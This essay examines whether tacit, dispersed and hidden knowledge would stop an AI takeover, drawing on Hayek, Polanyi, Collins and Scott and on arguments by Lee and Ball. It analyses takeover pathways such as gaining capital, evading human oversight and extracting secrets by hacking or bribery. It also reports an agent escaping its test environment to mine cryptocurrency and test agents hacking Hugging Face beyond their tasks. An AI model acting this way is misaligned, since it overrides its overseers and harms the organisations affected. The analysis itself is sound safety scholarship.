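# Tacit and local knowledge as an obstacle to AI takeover

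## What are tacit knowledge and local knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group can use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to tell by eye whether a cell culture is healthy. Local knowledge is knowledge of the particular circumstances of a time and place, such as which bridge floods in March or which clerk actually decides on permits. Some local knowledge is tacit, but much of it is easy to state, such as the clerk's name. Economists, philosophers and social scientists developed the two ideas in the twentieth century, partly to explain why outsiders with good theories and plenty of authority often manage other people's affairs badly.

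Both ideas now figure in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear a takeover, in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains control of the world against the will of humans and keeps it. They usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks. Some critics reply that ports, farms and power stations run on knowledge that nobody has written down and that is scattered among millions of people, and that an AI system without this knowledge would fail however well it could reason. Much of this reply comes from an older argument about socialism.

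### The man on the spot

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not tell which uses of machines, land and raw materials were wasteful, because it would have abolished the markets that gave them prices. The socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error when it saw shortages or surpluses. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Mises's younger colleague Friedrich Hayek argued that no such board could ever have the facts it needed.

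Hayek began by conceding to the planners that if a single mind had all the relevant information about resources, techniques and people's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. Economists already knew that, in the best allocation, the rate at which one good can replace another at the margin must be the same in every use. Suppose a ton of tin can replace two tons of aluminium in one factory and three in another. Moving a ton of tin from the first factory to the second then saves a ton of aluminium, and further moves keep saving aluminium until the two rates are equal. The knowledge problem is that nobody has the figures for all the factories. They exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people.

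Hayek meant knowledge of particular circumstances, rather than scientific knowledge, which a well-chosen panel of experts might command. His examples were a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows almost nothing except this month's opportunities, and someone who knows of a machine that stands idle half the week. A planning board works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in quality and location, and those differences may be the ones that matter for a decision. The facts also keep changing. Goods continue to arrive because managers make new arrangements every day, replacing one supplier with another as soon as the first fails to deliver. Hayek concluded that decisions that depend on such facts must be left to the "man on the spot".

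But the man on the spot sees only his own surroundings, and his decisions have to fit with everyone else's. Prices solve this, as Hayek showed with the example of tin. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of supply closes. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A manufacturer on another continent doesn't know which happened and doesn't need to. He uses less tin because it costs more, perhaps by switching to a substitute. The price of the substitute then rises, so its other users economise too, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes of the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people end up using these materials more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

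Hayek did not think the adjustment was perfect. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll 2026), a study of why software firms fail to act on ethical concerns, reconstructs his argument as five conditions. One is that prices bring about this adjustment only where there are institutions such as competition and property rights.

Hayek's case for leaving decisions to many separate actors could be entirely right even if human hunches lose their value. His essay speaks warmly of the trader's feel for circumstances, and readers sometimes conclude that intuition beats calculation. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, in *The Uses and Limits of Local Knowledge*, accepts the case against central planning but rejects that inference. Firms in a market have good reason to use whichever method works, and he thinks the advantage has been shifting towards computation. Chess programs overtook the best players, and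 fast computers closed the price gaps that financial traders once found by instinct.

### Knowledge that resists writing

Most of Hayek's examples are facts that the person who knows them could state in a sentence, but Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, was interested in knowledge that people cannot state. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave riding a bicycle and swimming as examples. To balance a bicycle at a given angle of lean, the rider must steer along a curve whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it does not enable a learner to ride.

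In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for this kind of knowledge in physics laboratories. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which earlier designs could not do. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later the North American scientists they had learned from.

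Nobody he spoke to had managed to build a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had brought in someone who had worked at one. A go-between could not help unless he had built a laser himself. Two people described trying and failing to learn from someone who knew all the details but did not have a laser.

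Part of the reason was that the experts were not aware of everything they knew. Only past experience let one of them see that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a component that everyone at the time thought insignificant. The shape of the electrodes caused a different problem. The source laboratory passed on a set of equations and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which one British group found impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

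Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything, and he thought his case unusually favourable to his thesis because the field was new and the work experimental. The setback from missing knowledge was also modest. He estimated that confusion about the electrodes wasted perhaps six months and £2,000, and talking to the right people resolved it.

Decades later he decided that he had been running different things together. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, now separates them:

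- *Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Nobody has written it down because someone is keeping it secret, or because the expert does not realise that the learner needs it. With some effort people can make it explicit, at least a piece at a time.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle. The person who has it cannot describe it, but Collins thinks that science can in principle.
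- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group and its way of life. Much of a master baker's work can be done by machine, he argues, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because the standard lies with the people who eat bread.

Collins holds that only collective knowledge cannot be described explicitly, "as far as we can foresee". He also concedes that much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational, so the standard demonstration of tacit knowledge was largely about things that someone could have written down but had not. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes the collective category, arguing that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact with one another, not that a group possesses knowledge as a group.

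### Metis, legibility and high modernism

The political scientist James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about how large schemes that governments imposed on people and land failed. Scott used the Greek word metis for practical skill gained by long experience in a particular setting. One of his examples is the advice that Squanto, a Native American, is said to have given English settlers in New England, to plant maize when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. Oak leaves open according to the local warmth that spring, whereas an almanac date that suits a valley is wrong for the hill above it, and wrong for both when spring is late.

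The squirrel's ear rule also shows that metis need not be tacit. Somebody had already codified the rule, meaning they had recorded it in a form that others could copy and use, and it works over a wide area. The observation is still local, because someone has to go and look at the oak.

Legibility is Scott's word for how well a distant authority can read, count and compare what happens in a place. Maps, registers of names and standard measures all increase legibility, but they all leave things out. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of Scott's book, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) retells Scott's story of the first railway from Paris to Strasbourg. An official drew the route straight east across the plateau of Brie, far from the populated Marne valley. The railway was ruinously expensive because it did not run where the passengers and goods were.

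High modernism is the confident belief that society can be redesigned from above along scientific lines. Scott's examples range from German scientific forestry to Julius Nyerere's Tanzania, where the government moved about five million farmers and their families into planned villages between 1973 and 1976. The sites were convenient for roads and services, but many had poor soil or were so far from the fields that farmers could not guard their crops, and crowding helped cholera spread.

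DeLong, who describes himself as a liberal Keynesian and not a follower of the Austrian school, thinks that Scott's central argument is Hayek's and that Scott should have acknowledged it. That seems right about the failure of central planning. But Scott adds that an authority that cannot understand a place may change the place until it can, and this matters for AI.

### Four different obstacles

Knowledge may be unwritten, dispersed, fast-changing or deliberately hidden. An argument that draws on Hayek, Polanyi and Scott together can easily conflate these four properties, but knowledge can have any of them without the others, and a method that overcomes one often does not help with another.

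Measurements of sapphire illustrate tacit knowledge. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire crystals, which is high when a crystal vibrates for a long time after being struck. Western laboratories did not repeat the result until the summer of 1999, some twenty years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge, which the Russian papers could not convey. People can overcome this problem by spending time with someone who has the skill, practising at length themselves, or working patiently to codify it.

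Knowledge of which machines in a country are idle is *dispersed*. Each owner could describe their own in a line, but no one has the full list. A survey or a shared database would produce one, and a rental market would make it unnecessary. Apprenticeship would not help, because the knowledge is already easy to put into words.

The list would also go out of date, because the set of idle machines is *fast-changing*. An inventory that was perfect on Monday will be wrong by Thursday if one firm has won an order and another has had a breakdown. Describing each machine in more detail wouldn't fix this. Either the reports have to arrive before the facts change, or the person next to the machine has to be free to decide how to use it.

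People also *deliberately hide* some knowledge, and the laser scientists were fairly frank about doing so. Many kept up an appearance of openness by answering whatever a visitor asked but volunteering nothing; one told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Epstein sees the same thing in regulation, where firms tell officials what the officials want to hear, and false figures are seldom caught. The remedy is to change people's incentives to talk, or to check their answers against independent evidence. The most advanced British laboratory, which had the least to fear from rivals, shared most freely.

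Economists have a well-developed theory of hidden information, principal-agent theory, in which better contracts and monitoring draw out what an employee knows and the employer does not. Gogoll points out that dispersed knowledge is a separate problem, because it can fail to reach the person deciding even when everyone is honest and willing to talk. Secrets are harder to distinguish from tacit knowledge. Collins classifies secrets as relational tacit knowledge, and Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that this category shows how ambiguous the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is. But on Polanyi's understanding, a secret that its owner could state in one sentence is not tacit.

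Real cases mix these properties, so removing one obstacle may only reveal another. A large enough payment might have persuaded a laser group to answer every question in full, but the group would still not have mentioned the transformer, because it did not know that the transformer mattered.

### When the planner is an AI

Hayek defined central planning as "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan". He added that everyone who runs a firm or a household also plans, so the dispute was over who should do the planning. An AI that commanded the armies and governments but left farms, shops and prices as it found them would have taken over without central planning in this sense. If it instead issued every factory's orders from one overall plan, it would be doing what Hayek said could not be done well.

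In between is a case Hayek had no reason to consider, in which thousands of copies of one system might each run a different plant and make decisions based on what they observe there. Power would be as concentrated as possible, since all the copies serve the same ends, but the decisions would be made on the spot. Hayek's argument is about whether the facts reach whoever decides, so it doesn't matter to his argument that the copies serve the same ends. They would still need some way to coordinate their decisions, as the users of tin do.

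Hayek was also asking how well a planner could use resources compared with a market. A takeover succeeds if whoever attempts it gains and keeps control, even if they waste a great deal. Scott grants that Soviet collectivisation, although a disaster for agriculture, gave the state control over grain and the countryside.

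## Why would missing knowledge stop an AI from taking over?

In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee used Hayek's argument against predictions of an AI takeover. Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, did much the same in *2023*, a 2026 essay subtitled "Or, Why I am Not a Doomer". Both argue that greater intelligence would not be enough to take over the world, though neither doubts that machines could become more intelligent than people, and Ball expects this within about ten years.

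### Why chess misleads

Lee was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated chess as a preview of other fields. Bostrom thought that once computers match people at a task, they keep improving and soon far surpass them. In 2023 the best chess program had a rating of 3545, against 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. Researchers who fear a takeover still cite board games as evidence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

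Lee thinks such games are a poor guide to anything else. As a student, he and two classmates wrote a chess program that beat their professor. It listed every possible sequence of four moves, scored the resulting positions by counting pieces (nine points for a queen, five for a rook) and worked backwards to the best first move, on the assumption that the opponent would always make the strongest reply. Faster computers and better algorithms let a program look further ahead with the same method. But the method works only because both players see the whole board and the rules fix what every move does. A general or an entrepreneur has to act on partial information and then find out what happens.

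Hidden information can't be the whole difference, though. One of Lee's readers pointed out that AlphaStar, a neural network, beats almost all humans at the video game StarCraft, in which players can't see everything their opponents have. A program can play both StarCraft and chess against itself any number of times and lose nothing by failing, but nobody can rehearse seizing a country that way.

### Why more computing power would not help

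Lee argues that knowledge matters at least as much as computing power outside games. He compares an AI system to a physics student. A bright first-year has plenty of fluid intelligence, the general ability to learn and solve new problems, but she is not yet good at physics. Reading twenty textbooks might take her to the frontier of the subject, but another 180 would not take her past it, because they would mostly repeat the first twenty. Lee suspected that AI systems would level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason.

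*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes frontier AI systems finding critical security flaws in some of the core infrastructure of the internet, so in at least one field AI systems have discovered things that no textbook contained. But software suits them unusually well, because they can test a suspected flaw on a copy of the program within seconds. Lee's claim is more likely to hold in fields where a test requires materials, people and months of work.

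Lee also argues that knowledge, unlike computing power, is not fungible. A processor used for designing rockets can be switched to designing chips, but a thorough knowledge of French literature is no use for either. If intelligence depended mainly on computing power, the owner of the best system could spend its profits on more processors and pull further ahead, until a single system was the best at everything from invention to military strategy. If it depends mainly on knowledge, the best AI for designing rockets will probably come from rocket companies, and the best for designing chips from chip companies. Armies and weapons makers will not give what they know to a rogue system. Lee accepts that AI systems may eventually outdo people at almost every cognitive task, but for these reasons rejects the claim that one system will master so many tasks so fast that it can take over.

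He thinks people who predict an AI takeover are repeating the mistake of Hayek's socialist opponents, who believed clever officials could survey the whole economy. Much of the knowledge that matters isn't in any public data set.

Two years later, Lee put more weight on the need for real-world trials in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025). This was his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the takeover scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could learn to design new life forms in less than a week. Yet they also say that engineers grow AI systems by a process with unforeseeable results, much as nobody could have predicted the peacock's tail from the theory of natural selection. Lee thinks that organisms, wars and elections are unpredictable in this way for anyone, however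 intelligent, so even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

Bostrom had already answered this in an interview with Lee. He said that a more intelligent designer has a huge range of designs to choose from and can pick one that works whatever the unknown quantities turn out to be, just as Lego bricks click into place without anybody measuring them. That seems right, since an engineer needs only one organism that works and does not have to predict what evolution would have produced. But we can only guess that such designs exist for the things a takeover would require, and someone would still have to build them.

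Lee's review also argues that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, whereas chess players start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining much political power, because it took a government to enrich the uranium and intercept the messages. The review adds that humans could ask other AI systems for advice, so the rogue AI would have to outwit people advised by the second-best AI. Similarly, a weak chess player facing an engine should win about half the time by copying the moves of that same engine. This argument assumes that the second-best system is nearly as good as the rogue AI and does not join it.

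### The genius whom Aristotle raised

Ball defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data. The more intelligent of two observers finds a pattern that fits better, or finds the same one from less data. He distinguishes this from knowledge, writing that Aristotle was surely more intelligent than he is but would do worse in a biology exam. Ball imagines a newborn baby who is certain to grow up with an IQ of 300, 500 or even 1,000, and whom Aristotle raises in ancient Greece. He doubts that this child would invent all of modern science within a few decades, because first principles explain only so much and the rest takes experiments. For some questions, such as exactly where rivers will form on a dry planet that is about to get rain, he thinks nothing is quicker than waiting to see.

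The story shows that intelligence does not produce knowledge from nothing, but a modern AI system is much better placed than the child. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026), a newsletter reply to Ball, imagines a mind far more capable than any human's in a data centre with much of humanity's written knowledge, while the rest of the world is frozen. The mind runs 10,000 copies of itself at ten times human speed, so it does about 274 years of thinking per day. The written record may well contain discoveries that nobody has made because the pieces lie in different fields. For instance, the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs came from a physicist who applied nuclear trace analysis to a layer of clay that palaeontologists had studied for years.

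But that physicist had to measure the clay, and in a frozen world the 10,000 copies could not measure anything. They might work out everything that follows from the record and still not know which clerk in a particular port decides on permits.

Ball's example of knowledge missing from the record is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips. Taiwanese law forbids making some of its information public. He says that other knowledge cannot be written down and is held only by the company's staff as a network, since no single employee knows it all. Ball presents this as Hayek's knowledge problem, but the example mixes secret, dispersed and tacit knowledge. An outsider could steal the secrets and interview engineers to piece together whatever they can describe. The tacit knowledge would be the hardest to get, but Ball does not estimate how much of TSMC's knowledge is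 tacit. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* concedes that such collective know-how exists but lists many ways to extract it, including hacking and bribery.

### Four obstacles together

Ball does not say that missing knowledge alone would defeat an AI. Ball names four obstacles to taking over the world:

- many of the steps need capital;
- the AI would have to deal with complex systems that even a superintelligence could not predict well;
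- it would have to find out esoteric and deliberately hidden knowledge;
- it would keep running into procedures with human oversight built in.

He rests his confidence on the combination, and says explicitly that no one of these would be enough.

How much the combination adds depends on whether the obstacles are independent, which Ball does not discuss. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of the four. If the chances are independent, it gets past all of them with probability ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 per cent. If the same abilities get it past all four, the probability stays at 50 per cent. The obstacles are probably only partly independent, since money buys information and a stolen password can defeat an approval procedure.

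*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* responds to the obstacles one at a time. It answers the first with the example of ROME, an agent that researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training. ROME got out of its test environment and began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. This is good evidence that AI systems can get some capital, but much weaker evidence for the claim Ball denies, that one system could overcome all four obstacles before anyone stopped it.

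### Ball's position since the essay

Ball's doubts about takeover never depended on slow progress in AI. In 2025 he had told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under twenty years. After writing the essay he joined OpenAI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His public emphasis has shifted somewhat since.

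In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (August 2026), Ball wrote that people are right to worry about what superintelligent AI "untethered" from human control might mean for their institutions and lives. He cited an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that agents can go beyond their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries. Hundreds of OpenAI's test agents had hacked parts of the platform in July, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). But he ranked the concentration of power as the largest long-run risk, and he did not mention the four obstacles.

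In October Ball told a Harvard audience that he rejected the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson, he argued that if people who held that view five or ten years ago had been told what today's systems can do, they would have predicted far more joblessness and loss of human control than has occurred. He admitted that he might be wrong, and that much of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors. Ball now treats loss of control as a serious worry, but this is compatible with the essay's claim that a successful takeover is highly unlikely.

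### The argument step by step

Neither writer lays the argument out formally. Put together, their versions come to something like this:

1. To gain control of the world and keep it, an AI system would need a great deal of knowledge about particular places, organisations and techniques. *(Empirical.)*
2. At the time of its attempt, it would lack much of that knowledge. *(Empirical.)*
3. It could not infer the missing knowledge from what it already knew, however intelligent it was. *(Partly a matter of definition, since intelligence and knowledge are different things, but how far inference can close the gap is empirical.)*
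4. The other ways of getting the knowledge, such as experiments and help from the people who have it, would be slow or would depend on human cooperation. *(Empirical.)*
5. Humans, with help from other AI systems, would use the delay or withhold the cooperation, and so stop the attempt. *(Empirical.)*

Therefore the attempt would fail.

Hayek strongly supports premise 2, at least for an AI in the position of a planning board, and gives some support to premise 3. He gives very little support to premise 1, since he asked how well planners would use power they already held. Without premise 5, which is easy to leave out, missing knowledge only delays a takeover. Lee's remarks about the AI's poor starting position and rival AI systems support premise 5, as does Ball's point that human oversight is an obstacle.

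### Better than humans, or all-knowing?

Ball's critics reply that an AI would not have to know everything to take over. It would only have to do better than humans, who don't know everything either. One reader commented on Ball's essay that predicting where every river will run in fifty years is far harder than building the machines that print advanced chips, which humans already do. The same reader mentioned AI 2027, a forecast in story form, in which an AI takes over through ordinary politicking, an industrial build-up and biological weapons. If the critics are right, premise 1 is false in the form Ball needs. A takeover would require some local knowledge, but perhaps no more than capable humans have gathered for their own projects.

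The reply works well against the dry planet example, and against Ball's mockery of Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligence could infer the theory of relativity from a few frames of a falling apple, because no plausible takeover depends on feats like these.

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* states that a superintelligence would by definition navigate complex systems better than humanity could. Ball objects to this kind of reasoning, in which a superintelligence can do something because it is a superintelligence. A system may be better than any human at thinking tasks and still know less about a Taiwanese chip plant than the people who have worked there for twenty years. The dispute is therefore about how much better an AI would have to be at reasoning to make up for a given disadvantage in local knowledge and resources, and neither side has an estimate of that.

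### Could humans cause human extinction?

Another objection to Ball is that his argument proves too much. No group of people has unlimited capital, can predict complex systems well, knows every secret or is free of all oversight. If these limits would stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, they should also stop any government or terrorist group, and there would be no need to worry about people causing human extinction. Yet many people think a nuclear war or an engineered disease could cause it. Ball himself expects malicious people to do great harm with AI, some of it possibly catastrophic. If they could do so without TSMC's secrets, it is hard to see why an AI acting alone would need those secrets. This is again an objection to premise 1, the claim that the attempt requires so much knowledge.

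Ball could answer that a catastrophe is not extinction, and that humans might not be able to kill everyone either. Critics of the takeover scenario have a better answer, that destroying takes less knowledge than ruling. An AI that means to stay in control has to keep power stations running and replace chips as they wear out, while someone who releases a pathogen has to do neither. The reader who defended the takeover scenario against Ball agreed that a takeover is unlikely as long as AI systems cannot do every economically important task, largely because they could not support themselves.

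On takeover itself, the comparison with humans even supports the critics, because no person or state has ever controlled the whole world. The objection therefore weakens Ball's broad conclusion, that an AI could not "eradicate or enslave humanity", much more than it weakens the narrower claim that an AI could not rule the world.

### An AI already on the inside

Lee's rogue AI is an outsider that has to get its knowledge from organisations with good reason to refuse. In his essay, Ball instead imagines a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, that is so deeply embedded in America's infrastructure and large organisations that life without it would be hard to picture. He raises the case because it might be harder to give good values to a successor that had read about humanity's dependence. But the case also counts against premise 2, because a system that already schedules the repairs,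 drafts the orders and answers the engineers' questions would have picked up much of the knowledge that an outsider lacks. Employees would supply more of it in the course of their work, as they do for chief executives who cannot operate any of the machines in the plant.

Ball's August post supports the same conclusion, although it is about human rulers. He observes that power has always depended on the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that automation may end this dependence. Automating their work would also remove many of the people who could refuse to cooperate with an AI, which weakens premise 5.

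One answer critics give is that an AI system can work in thousands of organisations without anyone pooling what its copies learn. A copy at a port and a copy at a chip maker learn different things, and both customers have commercial reasons to keep their information apart. If Lee's forecast is correct and companies build their knowledge into their own AI systems, that knowledge will be even more separate. The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to rely too heavily on this separation, because the agents involved built on one another's discoveries without permission.

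The other answer is that AI systems are taking over human work slowly, as Ball argued at Harvard, so a takeover attempt in the near future would still come largely from outside. But this makes premise 2 a claim about a particular period. It becomes less true with each job that an organisation hands over to AI, even if no AI does anything hostile.

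## Is the planner short of computing power or short of information?

Lee and Ball both use Hayek to argue that intelligence cannot make up for missing knowledge. But people who cite Hayek on this may have any of three difficulties in mind:

- *Computation*: a planner who had all the facts still could not work out the best plan in time.
- *Transmission*: the facts are too numerous, too short-lived or too hard to put into words for anyone to send them all to the centre.
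- *Discovery*: some of the facts come into being only when people choose and trade with something of their own at stake, so until then there is nothing to send.

More intelligence would help most with computation. It would help with transmission only to the extent that an AI could guess what people would have told it. It can't replace discovery, which requires somebody to act and see what happens. Economists' disagreements about AI and planning are mostly about how much discovery matters once AI has made computation and transmission easier.

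### How hard is the arithmetic?

Lange, who had defended planning boards in the 1930s, later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes this remark and Lange's estimate that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than half a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities, who rejected it because of its cost, over a trillion dollars in today's money.

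Lange was right about the speed, at least for a simple kind of plan. The economist Wassily Leontief described an economy by a table, A, of how much of each good it takes to make a unit of every other good. Total output, *x*, has to cover both what production uses up, A*x*, and what consumers are to receive, *d*, so *x* = A*x* + *d*. Given A and *d*, the planner solves for *x*. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, ran this calculation for 2,600 sectors in about 0.008 seconds. Realistic plans are harder because a planner also has to choose between production methods and allow for delays, but this difficulty is shrinking as computers get faster.

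Fernández Salguero also compared a planner with two kinds of market in a simulated economy with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner estimated demand with an error of about 3 per cent and then solved Leontief's equation. In the ordinary market, firms and prices adjusted over ten rounds. The other, a "meta-market", added stronger arbitrage and hedging. A scoring program combined eleven kinds of failure, such as unmet demand, inequality and corruption, into one loss figure. Across ten simulated worlds, the average loss was 0.10 for the planner, 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market. The results were almost the same in five further worlds, and a search for shocks under which the planner did worse than the meta-market found none.

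Fernández Salguero acknowledges that this is much weaker evidence for planning than it looks, and concludes that the simulation does not show planning to be superior. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, which left 61 of the 150 sectors in a typical world with no firm, and no firm could enter an empty sector. Only the planner could use the production table. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero, whatever the planner did. Four of the five types of world in the second test had already appeared in the first.

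The most important limitation for the knowledge problem is that the planner received a summary of each region's hidden local information. Hayek claimed that no planner could have this information, so a planner that wins after receiving it does not contradict him.

### How many messages does a good allocation take?

However, a planner may not need all the facts. *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) gives a small example. Two people each privately value an object at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it should go to whoever values it more. Reporting both values would take four bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), but two are enough. The first person says only whether her value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). If she says low, the second person takes the object unless his value is 0. If she says high, he takes it only if his value is 3. The object always goes to the right person,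 and nobody else learns the first person's exact value.

Segal points out that Hayek compared prices with only one alternative, in which everyone reports everything to a central board. Many other procedures fall between these two, with the board asking a few well-chosen questions. So Hayek's essay didn't settle whether another procedure could do as well as prices with even less communication.

Economists took up that question in the 1970s. They already knew that the right prices are enough to confirm that an allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Someone announces prices and a proposed set of trades, and each person checks that they would choose their own trade at those prices. Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, showed that in a textbook economy with divisible goods and no economies of scale, no other procedure that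 meets a continuity condition can confirm efficiency with fewer numbers. James Jordan later proved that the price mechanism is the only one that uses so few numbers and also leaves nobody worse off than if they had not traded.

These theorems support Hayek's view of prices, but they don't require a market. A planning board could announce the prices, as Lange proposed, and so could an AI. The theorems also cover only how many numbers are needed to confirm a good allocation, and finding the right prices may take many more messages.

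Finding the best division of goods can take far more communication when the goods come in whole units and their values depend on one another. A radio licence for one city, for example, may be worth more to a company that also has the licence for the next city. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that, in the worst case, any procedure for dividing 30 such items between two bidders so that the total value is as high as possible needs at least 155,117,520 bits of communication. With 30 items there are over a billion possible bundles, and a bidder may value each one differently.

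That figure is the number of ways to choose 15 items out of 30, and it comes from a counting argument. In the example, bundles of fewer than 15 items are worth 0 to a bidder, bundles of more than 15 are worth 1, and each bundle of exactly 15 may be worth either. The first bidder could then have any of 2 to the power of 155,117,520 sets of values. Each of these is paired with a second bidder whose values mirror the first bidder's, so that every division of the items is equally good. If two such pairs exchanged the same messages, they could swap second bidders without changing any message, and the procedure would choose the same division. But for at least one of the new pairs, that division would not be the best. So every set of values needs its own sequence of messages, and that many different sequences take at least 155,117,520 bits. A wrong division in this example loses at least half the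 available value, so the bound applies even to a procedure that guarantees only slightly more than half. Selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder already guarantees half.

For a computer, 155 million bits is only about 19 megabytes, but the number grows quickly as items are added. For 40 items, Nisan and Segal give a figure of about 16 gigabytes. That would take 164 years to type, but computers could still exchange it easily. For 100 items the same formula gives about 10²⁹ bits, and a link carrying a million gigabits per second would need over three million years to send them. A more intelligent planner would not shorten that time, because the theorem is about the amount of communication required and already assumes unlimited computing power at both ends.

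The bound limits markets as much as planners, because it covers every possible procedure, including auctions and ordinary buying and selling, and holds even if everyone is honest. If it is evidence that central planning is impossible, it is equally evidence that markets cannot guarantee the best result. Markets do function with one price for each good, so either most real preferences are simpler than the worst case or markets leave a lot of value unrealised, and probably both are true.

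Nisan and Segal identify some simpler cases. If the items are substitutes in a certain strict sense, one price per item is enough, and a reasonably short exchange will find the prices. If the items are identical, getting within a fixed percentage of the best result takes very little communication, although getting the exact best still takes a lot. It also helps to know in advance which preferences are likely, and a planner who already knows everyone's preferences needs no messages. So an AI that was good at predicting people could need fewer messages, but it would need evidence about them to make those predictions.

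These results all assume that people can state their values when asked, so they don't cover tacit knowledge. A faster connection won't help people convey knowledge they can't describe.

### Headquarters and the local managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI will make much more of this knowledge transferable, and that control will then tend to move to the centre. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The three parties first decide who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as getting to know a neighbourhood's tastes. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds on joining the others, taken over every order in which the three could join. Ownership strengthens a party's bargaining position, so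 an owner expects to keep more of what its effort produces and puts in more effort.

The result depends on two numbers:

- λ, the coordination gain, is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of just one. It is at least 1.
- α, local autonomy, is the fraction of the one-café product that the manager could achieve without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

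Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort produces *v* when the manager and headquarters run one café together. The manager joins before headquarters in half of the possible orders, and after headquarters but before the other manager in one-sixth of them. In the remaining third the manager joins last and ownership makes no difference, so those orders can be left out of the comparison. In the other orders, a manager who owns the café expects α*v*/2 + *v*/6 from the hour. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager has nothing to work with alone, but joining headquarters brings in the coordination gain, so the hour is worth λ*v*/6. The second amount is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Owning both cafés never reduces headquarters' own incentive to make an effort, so under this condition central ownership produces more in total. If managers could achieve a fifth of the product alone (α = 0.2), λ would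 have to exceed 1.6.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge to the model. They assume that each café is useless without what its own manager knows, and that the manager cannot hand this knowledge over. A headquarters that owns both cafés but has only one manager on its side then has only one working café, so the coordination gain no longer affects the comparison. Central ownership gives the manager *v*/6, while local ownership still gives α*v*/2 + *v*/6. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is, which is the model's version of Hayek's conclusion.

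If AI can codify the knowledge, headquarters can own it along with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Codifying the knowledge removes the reason local control was always better. Whether central control is better then depends on how much there is to gain from coordination.

A second version of the model deals with computation. There are now N managers, and headquarters can process information about only K of them, so it gets the coordination gain only for those K. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better when

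λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

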